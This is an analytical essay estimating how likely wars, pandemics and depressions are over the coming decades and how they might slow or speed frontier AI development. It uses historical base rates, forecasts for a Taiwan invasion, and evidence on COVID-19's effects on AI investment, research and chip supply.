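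If governments doubled their spending while the supply of chips stayed fixed, they would mostly drive up the price. They could still redirect chips, for example from video services to the leading laboratories. One reader of *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expected the United States to go further and merge its AI companies after an invasion of Taiwan. Merging four equally large companies would give the new one four times as much compute as each had before. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that equals a little over ten months of growth, and a government could do it only once. The same reader thought the merged company would still reach advanced AI far later than it would have in peacetime, because it could not find another tenfold increase in compute after the merger.

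Acceleration is therefore most plausible in a crisis that frightens governments without disrupting the chip supply. A stand-off between the United States and China would qualify, and so might a war elsewhere. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would frighten governments even more, but they would be unable to buy many of the chips they wanted.

### What a national project could lose

Even with enough chips, a government might organise the work badly. Secrecy stops researchers from learning from one another's results, so separate teams repeat the same mistakes. It also makes progress harder for outsiders to judge. Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that experts urged the Pentagon's newly renamed Super Intelligence Office to tell the public more, as its predecessor had done. The office is far from a secret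 wartime programme, but a war would give the government stronger reasons to withhold information.

Governments could also lose researchers by conscripting young engineers or assigning them to urgent military tasks with little long-term value. A war between the United States and China would strain the field particularly because, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note, China has nearly half of the world's top AI researchers. Scientists in the two countries would stop working together, and American officials might bar people with Chinese family ties from sensitive projects. Each country would then have fewer researchers to draw on.

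Rivals would also have strong reasons to sabotage each other's projects. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, and even assassinations, with little room left for safety research.

A government that fears a rival might try to slow it down rather than race it. According to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, China in 2025 seemed to be concentrating more on practical uses of AI, such as robotics, than on reaching AGI. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. It supports international cooperation instead, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. A crisis could make such cooperation harder to negotiate, but it might also give an exhausted government a welcome excuse to stop spending.

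### Where the three views part

People who expect delay, resilience or acceleration give different answers to four questions:

- How likely is a severe crisis in the time that remains? Part of this disagreement is really about when transformative AI will arrive.
- How fast would the chip supply recover? *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors could stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The resilience view can survive the shorter figure but probably not the longer one.
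- Would money and people come back? Investors may return to AI within months of a crash or avoid it for a decade. Researchers who lose their jobs may wait for better times, move abroad or leave the field for good.
- How would governments respond? They might protect AI companies and pay for more chips, but they might also divert the work to weapons, wreck a rival's laboratories or have too little money left to do any of this.

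## How often wars, pandemics and depressions happen

Historical records suggest about an 11% chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in the next 20 years, and about a 5% chance of a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza. Both figures depend heavily on the threshold for counting an event and the years the record covers. Neither figure accounts for whether the event would derail AI development.

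### War

The Correlates of War project, the usual source of data on wars between states, lists those that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the 95 that began between 1823 and 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. Most were too small to matter much to the world economy, so he looked separately at the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen of these large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

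Scholars call the period since 1945 the long peace. If it reflects a lasting change in how states behave, the rate since 1945 is the better guide to the future. If it was luck, the better guide is the rate for the whole record, which is one large war every seven or eight years. Clauset tested the second possibility by simulation. He kept the real starting dates of the wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, so that the underlying risk never changed. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began. A calm as long as the present one is therefore quite normal even if the risk of war stays constant. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset calculated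 that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

It would take so long because the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset finds that, above about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−1.53, so the number of wars at least that large falls in proportion to *x*^−0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, and long quiet periods separate them.

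There have been so few large wars that the test is weak and could miss a moderate fall in the risk. Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He told Nautilus that a richer model, with information on who fought, where and why, might settle the matter sooner. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did find a change in a slightly longer version of the same data. They modelled battle deaths in all the wars rather than focusing on the very largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely point when wars became less deadly.

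The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputed this in *Only the Dead* (2019). Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports one of his main findings, that the rate at which states started conflicts, excluding the two world wars, quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found him convincing on this point but thought he was partly attacking a straw man, since Pinker had described an uneven and reversible decline, mostly since 1945, rather than a steady one over centuries.

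Pinker and Braumoeller disagree most about wars between great powers. Pinker calculated that if such wars had continued at their rate from 1495 to 1945, the chance of seeing no more than one in the next 65 years would have been one in a thousand. Braumoeller put the chance of seven peaceful decades at 24%. They were probably counting different kinds of war. Braumoeller assumed a 2% chance each year, or about two wars a century, which fits wars that engulf the whole international system. Pinker's result requires about one war every seven years, so his count must include many smaller clashes between great powers.

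A forecaster who cannot choose between constant risk and lasting peace can weight the two theories by how well each predicted the years since 1945. Suppose they start out equally likely, and that the annual risk of a world-engulfing war is 2% under the first and 0.5% under the second. The chance of getting through 81 years without such a war is 19% under the first and 67% under the second, so the long peace lowers the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 23%. The chance of such a war in the next 20 years is then about 15%, compared with 33% if the risk has not changed. The 0.5% is only an assumption, but the example shows how eight decades of peace can justify a lower estimate without proving that the world has changed.

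Estimates of how often very deadly wars happen differ for a similar reason. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports Braumoeller's estimate of 13% per century for a war that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. Raising Clauset's threshold to 70 million would cut his 43% to a little over 20%, so most of the gap comes from the different thresholds.

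Battle deaths are a poor guide to how much a war would disrupt AI development. The Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s was among the bloodiest since 1945 but did little harm to computing. A blockade of Taiwan might cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips while killing almost nobody. If progress in AI provokes war, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue, historical rates also understate the risk of war.

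### Forecasts for Taiwan and nuclear war

No base rate exists for an invasion of Taiwan, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, which put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026. The author believed the Manifold questions covered only a full invasion, not a blockade, and that other markets gave a limited conflict higher odds.

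The two figures imply that if no invasion comes by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the following two years is (37 − 22)/78, or about 19%, which is roughly 10% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's earlier figure of 36% over 15 years, which they extended from a superforecasters' estimate, equals only about 3% a year. Over three years, the market's odds would give about 28% and the superforecasters' about 9%.

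The lower figure deserves at least as much weight. People who bet on an event years away tie up their stake until the question closes, so they have little reason to correct odds that are somewhat wrong. The essay's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it, and part of the period that figure covered has since passed without an invasion. But the superforecasters' estimate dates from 2023 or earlier, and spreading it evenly over 15 years ignores the possibility that China sees the next few years as its best opportunity.

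The odds also depend on what Taiwan does. One reader of the essay pointed out that Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme until the late 1980s and now has cruise missiles that can reach targets deep inside China, so Taiwan might deter an attack. Another replied that a new attempt to build nuclear weapons would make war highly probable.

For nuclear war, the record since 1945 contains no exchange between two nuclear-armed countries. That does not make the chance zero. A common way to handle an event that has never happened is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes at the outset that every possible annual hazard is equally likely and then updates on the record. After *N* years without the event, it gives the chance of at least one in the next *n* years as

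*n* / (*N* + *n* + 1)

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so at least two nuclear powers have existed for 77 years without a nuclear war. The rule gives about a 4% chance of one in the next three years and 20% in the next 20. This is probably too high, because the rule starts by treating very high risks as just as likely as low ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers by 2042 at 10%, about half as much. Sanders has finished near the top of several forecasting contests, which is some reason to trust his judgement, although such contests mostly reward predictions about more common events.

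If Taiwan is the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China, such a war should be less likely than an invasion of Taiwan, because the United States might choose not to fight. Suppose it would fight in half of all cases. The superforecasters' 9% chance of an invasion over three years would then imply a 4% to 5% chance of war. Nobody knows the right fraction, and American leaders might not know whether they would fight until an invasion began.

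### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues assembled a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021). They left out later epidemics, which vaccines and effective treatments cut short, because they wanted to know how diseases behave without medical intervention. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. By this measure, the 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand a year, and COVID-19 killed about 0.33 per thousand a year in its first 72 weeks.

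Like wars, epidemics follow a power law. The share of epidemics above a given intensity falls roughly as the intensity raised to the power of −0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Marani and colleagues assumed that this pattern has held since 1600, while the number of new epidemics per year has changed. Using the pattern and the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, they estimated that a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 can now be expected about once every 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489.

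Over the past four centuries, the yearly chance of a pandemic on the 1918 scale has varied between 0.27% and 1.9%. Marani and colleagues estimate one every 91 years at the outbreak rate from around 1918. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance over 20 years at 18% by assuming one a century, whereas the current outbreak rate gives only about 5%. But Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the number of outbreaks in the coming decades by bringing people into contact with new animal diseases. That would shorten the interval between 1918-scale pandemics to 127 years and raise the 20-year chance to about 15%.

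A pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would occur much more often, about once every 59 years. This figure is based on confirmed deaths, which undercount the real toll. If the real toll were three times as high, such a pandemic might occur less than once a century. Marani and colleagues also consider a scenario without lockdowns and other controls, in which COVID-19 might have killed eight times as many people. A pandemic of that intensity would occur about once every 209 years.

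Studies of influenza alone point to similar or higher rates. *Pandemic risk* counts six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, or about one every 50 years. It also cites modelling for the insurance industry that puts the annual chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%, two to four times the rate that Marani and colleagues find for all diseases together. According to *Global health 2050*, at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks occurred between 1918 and COVID-19, all much less deadly than COVID-19. Counting all of these would raise the rate to one pandemic every 15 years, but factories and laboratories stayed open during most of them.

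None of these rates covers engineered pathogens. No pandemic is known to have started with a deliberately engineered pathogen, so there is no historical rate to project forward, and the tools for making them are becoming cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from forecasts of about 2% to 6% over roughly 20 years, which imply between 0.1% and 0.3% a year. Adding that to the current natural rate of 0.25% a year for a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would raise the total to between 0.35% and 0.55%. Engineered pathogens could more than double the risk of a very severe pandemic but add much less to the risk of one like COVID-19.

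### Depressions

*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) counts falls of at least 10% in consumption or output per person, measured from the peak before the crisis to its lowest point. It leaves out countries whose records break off during wars, because the missing years almost certainly contain crises. It finds 95 falls in consumption across 24 countries and 152 falls in output across 36. Either count gives a country about a 3.5% chance of such a disaster each year. The average one lasted about three and a half years and cut consumption or output by a little over a fifth. Barro had earlier found a rate of 1.7% a year using a 15% threshold and only output data.

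The choice between consumption and output can affect the number of disasters counted as much as the threshold does. In Britain, output rose during both world wars while consumption fell by 17%, because of heavy military spending. In the United States, output fell by 16% after the Second World War as the army sent its soldiers home, but consumption did not fall. The United States has had five disasters since 1870 measured by output, but only two measured by consumption, with low points in 1921 and 1933. Barro and Ursúa consider either count an unreliable guide to the country's future, because they think it has mostly been lucky and that the experience of many countries is a better basis for forecasting.

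Recent decades have been much calmer in rich countries. From 1948 to 2006, the 21 rich countries in the consumption data had nine disasters, or about 0.7% a year for each country. Four of the nine were in Iceland, where fishing was partly to blame. Poorer countries in the sample had 29 over the same period, including several during the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s and the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. Forecasters who think central banks and deposit insurance have made rich economies safer will prefer the 0.7% rate, but it is unreliable for forecasts that include war if those economies avoided disaster mainly because they avoided large wars.

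A depression in one country may leave AI funding elsewhere untouched, so worldwide disasters are more relevant. Huang, Jin and Zhou (2025), in *Real(istic) Time-Varying Probability of Consumption Disasters*, distinguished worldwide disasters from national ones using a statistical model of consumption in 42 countries, with records going back to 1833. The model puts the probability that a worldwide disaster was under way above 50% in 1914–16, 1931 and 1940–44. Lowering the threshold to 25% adds 1838–39 and most of the years around the other three periods. The financial crisis of 2007–09 does not meet either threshold.

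At the higher bar, three worldwide disasters in about 190 years give an annual hazard of 1.6%. Two were world wars and only the Great Depression began in peacetime, so the rate of worldwide depressions without a world war is about 0.5% a year, close to the one in 200 years that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Because this rate is based on a single event, its 95% confidence interval is very wide, from one in about 34 years to one in about 7,500.

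Investors' behaviour is another guide to the danger, but not a very reliable one. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate based on the prices of options that pay out if share prices fall far enough. It put the chance of an economic disaster at 42% at its peak in 2008, but they argue that such estimates may measure fear as well as real risk. The American Prospect reports that Barro gave the United States a 20% chance of a depression in a newspaper article during that crisis. His data contained 84 depressions and 195 stock-market crashes, and 58 of the crashes, about 30%, coincided with a depression. The United States avoided a depression-sized fall of 10%, which is consistent with a 20% forecast but does little to test it.

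### The odds by horizon

The table applies the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T* to each annual hazard. The rows overlap, so their figures can't be added.

| Event and basis for the rate | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large war between states, at the 1940–2003 rate (Clauset) | 22% | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War (Clauset) | 2% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
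| Great-power war, two per century | 6% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Great-power war, adjusted for peace since 1945 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Invasion of Taiwan, superforecasters' rate (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 9% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| Invasion of Taiwan, Manifold's odds | 28% | – | – | – |
| Nuclear war between great powers (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders) | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Pandemic like COVID-19, natural (Marani and colleagues) | 5% | 8% | 16% | 29% |
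| Pandemic like 1918, natural, current rate (Marani and colleagues) | 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Pandemic like 1918, natural, if outbreaks triple (Marani and colleagues) | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Depression in a given country, since 1870 (Barro and Ursúa) | 10% | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| Depression in a given rich country, 1948–2006 rate (Barro and Ursúa) | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| Worldwide depression, any cause (Huang and colleagues) | 5% | 8% | 15% | 27% |
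| Worldwide depression without a world war (Huang and colleagues) | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The Manifold row stops at three years because its odds run only to the end of 2029. Over that period, an invasion of Taiwan is the most likely of the events that would directly threaten the supply of advanced chips, even at the superforecasters' lower rate. Each of the worst catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic on the scale of 1918, has only a few per cent chance of happening in the next five years.

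### Whether crises come in clusters

The formula treats every year as independent of the last, but crises bunch together. In Barro and Ursúa's fuller list, which covers 35 countries, 75 of 134 consumption disasters fell between the start of the First World War and the end of the Second, a period that makes up less than a quarter of the years since 1870. Gaps in the older records exaggerate this somewhat. Still, if disasters struck each country independently at 3.5% a year, the 35 countries together would have about one new disaster a year, fairly evenly spread. Instead, 20 fell in the First World War, 18 in the Great Depression and 23 in the Second World War.

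Huang and colleagues allow for this bunching by letting the risk vary. Each country has an index *y*, and its chance of being in a disaster in a given year is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*y*)

In calm times *y* drifts back towards its usual level. A worldwide disaster, or one in the same country the year before, can make it jump. If *y* is normally −4, the risk is about 1.8%. A jump of 2 raises the risk to about 12%, and a jump of 4 raises it to 50%. The long-run average therefore overstates the danger in calm years and badly understates it once a crisis has begun.

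There is good evidence that war causes depressions. Both world wars brought worldwide falls in consumption, and 45% of the 58 depressions that Barro matched with stock-market crashes were associated with war. The First World War may also have worsened the 1918 pandemic by crowding soldiers together and moving them around the world. Barro and Ursúa suggest that the influenza contributed to the slumps of 1920 and 1921, although the end of wartime spending could also explain many of them.

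The evidence that depressions cause great-power wars is thinner. The Great Depression helped to bring Hitler to power, which makes it a plausible cause of the Second World War. But none of the dozens of national depressions since 1945 led to a war between great powers. A worldwide depression might be more dangerous than a national one, but the Great Depression is the only clear peacetime example.

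When crises cluster, the chance of at least one depends only on how often a first crisis occurs, because the crises that follow from it don't raise that chance. It is hard to decide how many first crises history contains. Since 1870 the world has had two world wars, the 1918 influenza and the Great Depression. If these were four separate events in 156 years, the chance of at least one in the next 20 years is 41%. If the influenza belonged with the First World War, and the Depression led to the Second, there were only two independent starts and the chance is 23%. If the First World War led to all the others, there was only one and the chance is 12%.

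But clustering raises the chance of several crises happening together. Over 20 years, the table gives a 15% chance of a great-power war and a 10% chance of a worldwide depression not caused by a war. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1.5%. If four in five great-power wars caused a worldwide depression, it would be at least 12%. AI developers who faced a great-power war would then probably face a depression as well.

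## What the COVID-19 pandemic did to AI research and investment

COVID-19 seems to have slowed hiring and some university research in AI for about a year, but it did not noticeably interrupt the growth of frontier AI. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it sounds, because the virus killed mostly older people and barely disrupted the most important chip factories in 2020, and governments responded with large economic stimulus.

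### What forecasters expected

Tim Hwang's *The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (2020) described three ways the pandemic might affect machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. The first was an "AI winter", in which the recession would end the easy funding for speculative research, and papers, job advertisements and new collaborations would all decline. The second was a shift in the research agenda, in which overall activity would stay steady but researchers would change topics, perhaps dropping work on fairness or on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The third was an "AI spring", in which demand would grow as health agencies used AI to trace the virus and businesses automated to protect themselves from future outbreaks.

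Hwang worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had just started a forecasting project called Foretell. Its roughly 1,000 forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted measurable indicators of each scenario. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, explain how the project then compared each figure with a projection of its past trend:

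departure = (actual value − projected value) / size of the projection's 95% confidence interval

For example, US trade with China was $560 billion in 2020, while the projection was $635 billion with an interval of $151 billion. The shortfall was about half the interval, so the departure was −0.5. That put trade below trend, because CSET counted anything between −0.3 and 0.3 as on trend, though it chose that cut-off arbitrarily.

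| Indicator | Crowd's forecast | Outcome | Departure from trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review), July–September 2020 | 10,793 | 10,808 | −0.4 |
| US job postings requiring machine learning, July–September 2020 | 37,271 | 39,364 | −0.2 |
| Funding raised by private US tech companies, July–December 2020 | $73.7 billion | $59.0 billion | −0.3 |
| Share of US corporate AI press releases that mention ethics, 2021 | Probably above 4.5% | 3% to 4.5% | – |

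The AI winter did not come. The first three indicators were all slightly below their projections, but even the largest shortfall was within the range expected from past variation. The forecasts for papers and jobs were very close, although forecasters could keep revising them until the quarter ended.

The term "AI spring" seems to describe 2021 better than 2020. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many U.S. job postings requiring machine learning skills will be published* (2021), U.S. employers posted 60,006 machine-learning jobs in the first quarter of 2021, a result crowd forecasters had given only an 11% chance, and more than 130,000 in the second half of the year.

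It is harder to judge whether the pandemic changed what AI researchers study. Foretell had no questions ready on reinforcement learning or fairness when Hwang wrote, and press releases are a poor guide to research topics. Computer vision made up 33% to 36% of AI preprints in late 2020, almost exactly its projected share, which suggests little change. The largest departures from trend on CSET's list concerned where people worked. Remote software-engineering jobs were 1.6 above trend, and the share of O-1 visas (for people of extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals was 1.5 below it.

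### Money and jobs

Total investment in AI rose by 40% in 2020, to $67.9 billion, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University. More than half of the increase came from mergers and acquisitions, which rose by 121.7%. An acquisition changes who owns a company without necessarily paying for new research. The survey's two prominent examples of these deals are Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment, and Capgemini's purchase of Altran. The companies had agreed to both deals in 2019, before the pandemic.

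Private investment in AI companies rose by only 9.3% in 2020, to about $42 billion. Investment in drug discovery rose by nearly $11 billion, to $13.8 billion, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. If the totals for AI and drug discovery are comparable, investment in everything else fell by about a fifth, from roughly $36 billion to $28 billion. The pandemic may therefore have redirected private investment more than it increased it.

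ABI Research, a market-research firm, instead found that venture funding for AI fell by 33.9% in 2020, from $22.7 billion to $15 billion, and attributed most of the drop to COVID-19. Its totals are so much smaller than the AI Index's that the two must have counted different deals. ABI Research also reported that some established start-ups waited until 2021 to raise money, which would mean that some of the funding was only delayed. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) supports this reading, as it found that private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, to about $93.5 billion.

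Companies that merely used AI had mixed experiences. In a McKinsey survey, half said the pandemic had not affected their investment in AI, 27% had increased it and slightly fewer had cut it. *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020* (Vanian, 2021) reported on an O'Reilly Media survey in which 26% of respondents had AI products that earned revenue, about the same as a year earlier. Some firms had postponed AI projects to save money, and many preferred to buy what they needed urgently, such as video-conferencing software. But O'Reilly surveyed three times as many people as the year before, so respondents new to AI may have hidden some growth among the earlier group.

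The number of AI jobs advertised in the United States fell about 8%, from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020. AI's share of all job postings also fell, for the first time in six years. Employers probably froze hiring during the recession and then caught up, since machine-learning postings rose from 39,364 in one quarter to 60,006 two quarters later. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested in Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021) that the American market was more mature than others, since hiring continued to grow in the other countries the AI Index examined. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because a mature market would not normally rebound so quickly.

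Defence funding did not make up the shortfall, at least at first. The US Department of Defense awarded $41.3 million in AI grants between July and September 2020, less than half of the $94.6 million that forecasters expected, according to CSET Foretell. On the acceleration view, frightened governments will spend more on AI, but the pandemic gave the Pentagon little reason to fear a rival's AI.

### Papers, conferences and scientists' time

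Measures of AI research in 2020 contradict one another. The AI Index found that the number of AI journal papers grew by 34.5%, compared with 19.6% the year before. Future Jobs Canada, a project at the University of Toronto, found that growth in AI and data-science papers had almost stopped or gone into reverse:

| At least one author in | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2020 | Change in percentage points | COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people |
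|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.2% | −2.7% | −17.9 | About 10,000 |
| United Kingdom | 17.9% | −4.9% | −22.8 | 6,761 |
| Canada | 19.0% | 1.3% | −17.7 | 3,723 |
| China | 27.9% | 1.5% | −26.4 | 8 |

Papers written entirely by British authors fell by 13.8%. The Canadian project attributes the slowdown to the pandemic and links larger falls to higher infection rates, but its own figures don't fit that link well. China had the sharpest slowdown despite almost no recorded infections, while the United States had the most infections and one of the mildest slowdowns. Lockdowns may have mattered more than illness, and China's were severe early in 2020. Some of the slowdown may also reflect incomplete data, because databases often take months to add recent papers.

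Many papers that appeared in 2020 reported work from 2019, so disruption to new projects might not show up until later. Preprint counts offer weak evidence of this. Researchers posted fewer than 26,000 AI preprints in the second half of 2021, an outcome to which Foretell's crowd of forecasters had given a 1% chance (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021). The forecasters may have been too optimistic, but the shortfall is consistent with projects that never started in 2020.

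Requests to Canada's national computing service, which allocates time on shared machines to academics once a year, also suggest delayed damage. Requests for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI researchers use, had risen steeply until 2019. They fell significantly in autumn 2020, according to Future Jobs Canada's *Computer hardware requests for CPU and GPU resources*, and requests for ordinary processors grew more slowly. The 2020 requests were for work from April 2021 to March 2022, so Canadian academics were still planning less research well after the first lockdowns.

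Conference attendance, by contrast, almost doubled across nine large AI conferences as most of them moved online, though watching a talk from home takes much less effort than flying to another continent. One robotics conference reported more than 25,000 attendees after leaving its videos up for three months. These figures show that researchers could still follow one another's work, but not whether they formed the new collaborations that often begin at conferences, which Hwang had wanted to track.

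AI research was better placed than most fields to continue through lockdowns, because computer scientists probably lost less research time than most other scientists. In April 2020 the economist Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 scientists in the United States and Europe and found that their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Research time fell most in laboratory subjects such as chemistry and biology, and least in fields that need little equipment, including computer science and mathematics. Parents of young children lost more time than others in every kind of field.

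### Compute and the main results

Frontier AI companies kept increasing their training compute during the pandemic. Google's language model T5, published in October 2019, took about 3.3 × 10^22 calculations to train. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23, and Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24. Compute grew about 76-fold from T5 to PaLM in two and a half years, or between fivefold and sixfold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's long-run trend. Growth from GPT-3 to PaLM was only about threefold a year, but GPT-3 had been far ahead of its competitors. Large training runs also continued during the pandemic's first year. DeepMind finished Gopher, which used about twice as much compute as GPT-3, in December 2020 and published it a year later.

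Chip sales also rose quickly, with no sign of an interruption. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $3.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2020, then $6.7 billion, $10.6 billion and $15.0 billion in the next three years. Part of the first increase came from buying Mellanox, and not all of these products were used for AI.

The two most famous AI results of 2020 are limited evidence of the pandemic's effect on research, because both projects began before it. OpenAI built GPT-3 mostly before the lockdowns, using text collected up to 2019 and an approach that its researchers had already tested on smaller models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in November 2020 with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements. DeepMind had spent most of the time since winning the previous contest, in 2018, redesigning the system.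 Its staff had to finish the work from home, and the contest ran during the pandemic, so AlphaFold 2 is at least evidence that a late-stage project could survive the disruption.

Results from 2021 and 2022 are a better test of whether the pandemic slowed AI research, since developers did most of that work under pandemic conditions. Those results included Codex, which writes computer code, the image generator DALL-E 2, and the language model PaLM. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. If COVID-19 delayed any of these, it probably did so by only months.

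### The chip shortage

The pandemic caused a serious shortage of computer chips, which began in late 2020 and lasted into 2023 for some products. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled their chip orders. Chip factories gave the capacity to makers of laptops, games consoles and other goods that people wanted during lockdown. Car sales then recovered much faster than expected, and carmakers had to wait behind these other customers for chips.

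Several disruptions made the chip shortage worse. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas cut off power to several chip factories, and a month later a fire damaged a Japanese chip factory that supplied much of the car industry. Lockdowns in Malaysia closed plants that package and test chips. Customers who feared running out ordered more than they needed, which made waits longer. The US Department of Commerce found that the typical manufacturer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

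The worst shortages were of cheap chips made with older technology, such as microcontrollers (which run a car's windows or brakes) and chips that regulate power. Companies had little reason to build new factories for these low-profit products, so supply could not expand quickly. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortages would cut carmakers' 2021 production by 7.7 million vehicles.

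AI processors come from newer production lines, and their buyers could pay far more. Nvidia launched its A100, the main AI chip of the period, in May 2020 and sold it in growing numbers throughout the shortage. The shortage still affected AI developers somewhat, because servers also contain cheap power chips, and networking equipment sometimes took most of a year to arrive. Nvidia might have sold more without these problems, but the growth in its revenue and in training compute suggests that the shortage slowed frontier AI only slightly.

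The severe shortage of AI chips in 2023 came from demand for AI and would have happened without the pandemic. After ChatGPT's success, companies ordered far more of Nvidia's newer H100 chips than its suppliers could package.

### How much of this the pandemic caused

The pandemic's effect on AI can only be judged against how fast AI would have grown without it, so a fall in 2020 and a boom in 2021 do not by themselves show that the pandemic slowed AI and then sped it up. Private AI investment rose by 59% in 2018, 5.7% in 2019 and 9.3% in 2020. Growth in 2020 looks like a mild acceleration compared with 2019, but a sharp slowdown compared with the average for the previous two years, about 30%. The number of newly funded AI companies fell from 1,051 to 762 in 2020, but it had been falling since 2017, so the pandemic cannot be the only reason.

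Government rescue measures complicate the comparison further. The US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero in March 2020, and Congress approved about $5 trillion of relief over the following year. Low interest rates particularly help companies whose profits lie far in the future, as those of AI start-ups did. At 5% interest, a profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $61 today, but at 2% it is worth about $82.

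The timing suggests that low interest rates explain much of the 2021 boom. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and they were above 4% by the end of the year. According to a later AI Index series reported by Quartz, global corporate investment in AI fell by 31% in 2022, from $276.1 billion to $189.6 billion. Investment in technology of all kinds fell at about the same time, so doubts about AI in particular were probably not the cause.

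Frontier training continued despite the fall in investment. Google could pay for PaLM out of its profits, and OpenAI had Microsoft's backing. CSET found that the combined revenue of the five largest American technology companies stayed almost exactly on trend during the pandemic. The companies that mattered most to frontier AI had a steady income, partly because locked-down customers spent more time and money online. A recession that hurt those companies would be a much greater threat to frontier training.

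### A deadlier pandemic

The 1918 influenza killed an unusually large number of people between 20 and 40, the ages at which many engineers and technicians work. It was about 17 times as intense as the first 72 weeks of COVID-19, according to Marani and colleagues' figures. A disease like that would also reach places that COVID-19 mostly spared in 2020, such as Taiwan, which recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths that year. Revenue at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC rose by about a quarter in the same year.

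Staff absence would be a bigger danger to a fab than deaths, because many more people would be ill, caring for relatives or afraid to come in. Deaths alone might not stop the fab, since managers could probably cover most of the lost work if 2% of the staff died. Suppose a fab depends on 200 specialist teams of four, each able to work with only one member present. If each person has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that a whole team is missing is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, so the fab almost always has every skill it needs. At 40% absence the chance rises to 0.4^4, or 2.6%, and about five teams would be missing on an average day. The real number could be higher, since people who work together tend to infect one another.

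Fabs have some protection from pandemics because their clean rooms filter the air and staff already wear suits and masks. The memory maker YMTC kept its Wuhan fab running through the city's lockdown in early 2020. Managers can also house workers on site, as Chinese factories did during later lockdowns. But closed borders could still stop production by cutting off foreign supplies and visiting engineers.

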